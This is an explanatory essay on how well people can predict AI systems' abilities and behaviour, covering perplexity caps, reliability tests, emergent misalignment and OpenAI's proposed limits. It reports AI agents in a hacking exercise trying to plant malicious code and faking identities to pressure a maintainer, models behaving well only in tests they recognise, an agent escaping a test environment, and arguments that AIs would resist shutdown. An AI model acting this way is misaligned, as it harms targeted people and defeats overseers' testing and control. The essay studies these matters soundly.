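*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published by Ivanov in November 2026, connects average error directly to ability. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download and fitted a formula that predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and its average error before the final stages of training. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, but Ivanov fitted it to the same 19 models, which is easier than predicting the score of a new one. An overall score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. When OpenAI published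 its graph of errors, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error.

### Reliability on easy tasks

A model that can do a task may still fail at it some of the time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Questions in a family differ only in details such as names, colours or the order of clauses, and should be equally difficult. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times.

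The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this score. The table includes some weaker models, and its last column shows what the strictest score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

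| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models do much better than the figures in the last column because their errors cluster on particular questions. A model tends to repeat its result on a question, whether right or wrong, so it is fairly predictable on a question that someone has already tested several times.

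A model's behaviour is much less predictable when the question changes slightly. The questions came in families of four versions. For the best 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one version and answered the other three correctly every time. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, close to the 77.4% it would have passed if its failures on the four versions had been unrelated. A developer who finds and fixes one failure therefore learns little about where the next one is.

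Human intuition about difficulty doesn't help much either. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always get right, and did well at counting objects, one of the models' weakest areas. Questions that all four human testers had solved were, if anything, slightly harder for the models than questions that one tester had missed. But different models tend to fail on the same questions, so the failures aren't random. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed at the same version. That version accounted for 78 failures, and the other three together for 11. Someone who had seen one model fail there could have predicted that most of the others would too, without knowing why.

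These failure rates are higher than a user would normally see, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were writing the test. Human testers got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, and each of the five best models scored higher. But people mostly know what kinds of mistakes to expect from one another and can plan around them, whereas they have had much less practice with a system that can prove a theorem but miscount the mugs.

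### Conduct in new situations

It is harder to predict how a model will behave when it has a choice than how it will answer questions with right answers, like those in *Humanity's First Exam*, but researchers have made some progress where the situation is familiar. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of a limited number of requests. The most dangerous requests in the sample followed a regular pattern, which the researchers extended to predict the risk from up to a thousand times as many requests. A company can use this method to learn that a problem too rare to appear in testing will appear once millions of people use the model. But the method assumes that those people will make the same kinds of requests as the testers did.

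The best-known failure to predict an AI system's behaviour followed a change in its training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of these questions, its answers were malicious about 20% of the time, while the original model's never were.

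When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same flawed code without becoming malicious elsewhere, so the code alone didn't cause the change. To predict this, someone would have had to know that the model would connect secretly harmful code with harmful behaviour in general, but wouldn't do the same with bad code that the user had openly requested.

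*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025), which studied the effect further, reports that a survey of experts before the result was published showed it to be highly unexpected. The survey was a fair test of foresight because the experts had to answer before they knew the result.

However, behaviour that researchers failed to foresee may still be predictable. Once they knew about the effect, they could produce it on purpose. Turner and colleagues did so by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion connection strengths. OpenAI researchers then found a pattern of activity inside the model that accompanied the malicious answers, and showed that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse the change.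 A developer in 2026 can therefore predict and test for something that surprised almost everyone at the start of 2025, though these results don't show how many similar surprises remain.

### What a model says and what it does

A model may condemn an action in conversation and still take it during a task, so asking a model what it would do may not predict its behaviour. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises in which the models had internet access and their usual safeguards were switched off. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of AI agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code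 into a public software project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. These efforts failed, and the institute knows of no harm.

The targets were real people and organisations. If asked beforehand whether it is acceptable to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code, one of the models might well have answered that this would be harmful. Anyone who relied on such an answer would have predicted the model's behaviour wrongly.

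People also fail to live up to their stated principles, but the gap between words and actions matters more in a system that has learned from a vast amount of human writing how a decent person would reply. Its answer to a question about ethics is good evidence that it knows what people consider harmful, but much weaker evidence of what it will do halfway through a hacking task. The models were asked to hack and ran without the usual safeguards, so the exercise doesn't show how often they would do such things in ordinary use.

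Testing a model is a better way to predict its behaviour than asking it what it would do, but recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests of their conduct, often because the environment looks fake. This weakens any prediction based on such tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations of some kind, recognises 80% of the tests that imitate them, and behaves well in every test it recognises. The testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of their tests and underestimate the real rate by a factor of five. If the next model recognises 95% of the tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.25% even if its real conduct is unchanged. More tests of the same kind would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. Realistic tests and records of real use help, but there are no records of a dangerous action that nobody has yet seen.

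### Whether people can predict a smarter mind

All the models in these experiments were weaker than people in some important respects. Vinge thought that people would be unable to foresee events at all once minds greater than theirs took over. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has turned part of this idea into a short proof. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he starts by assuming that a person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the assumption must be false.

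The proof concerns predicting every decision exactly, so a person may still be able to predict most of them, and in practice many are easy to predict. A chess novice can see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, because any other move would be absurd. The proof also assumes that the person works unaided. Someone with an identical copy of a chess program, running with the same settings, can find out its next move without being able to play chess. This is a poor substitute for understanding, because the copy computes the move. It also works only if the copy faces exactly the same situation, which is possible in chess but not for an AI that has to deal with customers, competitors and the news.

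People often need to predict only the outcome of a system's behaviour, not its exact choices. If a chess program is rated 800 points higher than its opponent, the odds of its winning are about 100 to 1, so an observer who can't foresee a single move can still be confident that it will win. That result is easier to predict than the result of a game between two beginners, even though the observer may understand the beginners' moves perfectly well. If the observer knows the program's goal, greater intelligence makes the result easier to predict even though it makes the individual steps harder to foresee.

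Science often deals with complicated systems this way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses "emergence" in an older sense. A system of many parts has an emergent property when a few higher-level quantities can replace a detailed description of the parts. For example, an engineer predicts the pressure in a boiler from its temperature, without following any molecule. Similarly, a goal can summarise millions of calculations in a chess program. Emergence in this sense makes a system easier to predict, whereas the "emergent abilities" of language models are abilities that nobody could predict.

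### When knowing the goal is enough

Programmers write a chess program's goal into its code, and the rules of chess determine which moves it can make and whether it has reached that goal. No legal way of winning is worse for the opponent than any other, so a prediction that the program will win covers everything that matters.

The hacking exercise met only some of these conditions. The institute had set the goal itself and could reasonably predict that capable agents would pursue it. But it didn't foresee that they would invent people to pressure a stranger, which was the important part. Outside a game, a more capable system has more ways to reach a goal, including more that its owners never thought to forbid. Knowing the goal is enough to predict acceptable behaviour only if every available way of reaching it is acceptable, or if the goal itself rules out the unacceptable ones.

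Knowing how skilled a system is doesn't help predict the result if its goal is unknown. A chess program that can beat an amateur in almost every game could lose almost every game if its programmers rewarded losing, so an observer who doesn't know which reward they chose can't predict who will win. Language models are closer to this case because their developers don't write goals into them directly. Developers reward certain answers in training, then try to work out from the model's behaviour what goals it has learned. *Emergent Misalignment* suggests that 6,000 examples can change those goals in ways that experts don't expect.

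Even so, a few predictions may be possible without knowing an AI's goal. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. Vinge's prediction that a fast captive mind would escape its keepers relies on similar reasoning. The argument is plausible for a system that consistently pursues a large, open-ended goal, but weaker for one whose aims are modest or change from one conversation to the next, as may be true of today's models. It also lets us predict only that people and the AI would come into conflict, not how or when.

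### Altman's proposed limit

In the December 2026 podcast, Altman argued for limiting how far AI can get ahead of people, so that they "can still understand and make good predictions about the future", as Sanders reports. He doesn't expect the limit to last forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too. According to Stanciuc, he described himself as a natural accelerationist who had come to this conclusion with regret.

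A written version, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, appeared a week earlier under the names of Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI itself. It proposes that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold. The essay's main reason is a warning, reported in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals were exactly what they wanted. The chess argument gives some reason to doubt this, because people can rely on a program they don't understand if its goal is right. But they would first have to confirm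 that the goal was right, which is difficult when the system is much smarter than the people testing it.

OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects a model's error in predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so this error is the natural thing to track. Scaling laws let developers estimate the error before training a model, so they could know in advance that a planned model would cross a limit, whereas a test of abilities has to wait until the model exists. A limit on perplexity would also cover improvements in training methods, which a limit on the number of chips would miss.

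However, the measure covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, so it leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's error would have allowed all of that progress.

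Ivanov's formula suggests how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models. Progress at a fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this applies to the leading companies, a cap would at most halve their pace. Ivanov warns that it may not apply, particularly if a cap leads companies to put all their effort into other ways of improving a model. He also thinks half speed could be better than no limit, and might even be the right pace.

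Companies could also manipulate the score. Ivanov describes a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that real text contains, but it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector might miss less obvious tricks. Even without manipulation, scores are hard to compare between companies, because they depend on the text used and on how each model divides it into tokens. Ivanov tested all his models on the same text and corrected for the tokens, which was possible only because he could download them.

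The most serious difficulty is deciding where to put the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't name a first threshold, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. But nobody has a formula that converts perplexity into how well people can monitor a model, and nobody predicted which abilities models would have at each level of error. Companies would be limiting perplexity, the quantity they can predict best, to control the one they can predict least. They would also have little time to learn from mistakes. If a threshold were 0.05 below the current error, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach it at its earlier pace, but about four months at its pace since February.

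OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. It therefore has an interest in shared limits, which would spare it that disadvantage. But publishing its scores gave those competitors useful information about its progress, which is some evidence that it is sincere.

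A less intelligent AI might not be more predictable. Emergent misalignment appeared in GPT-4o and in much smaller models, all far below any limit OpenAI has in mind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the most capable models were generally also the most consistent. A cap might still be worthwhile, since a weak system that does something unexpected is easier to stop than a strong one, and a slower pace gives researchers more time to find the next surprise before the model is in use. Both benefits come from limiting the damage done by wrong predictions, which people would still make about models below the cap.
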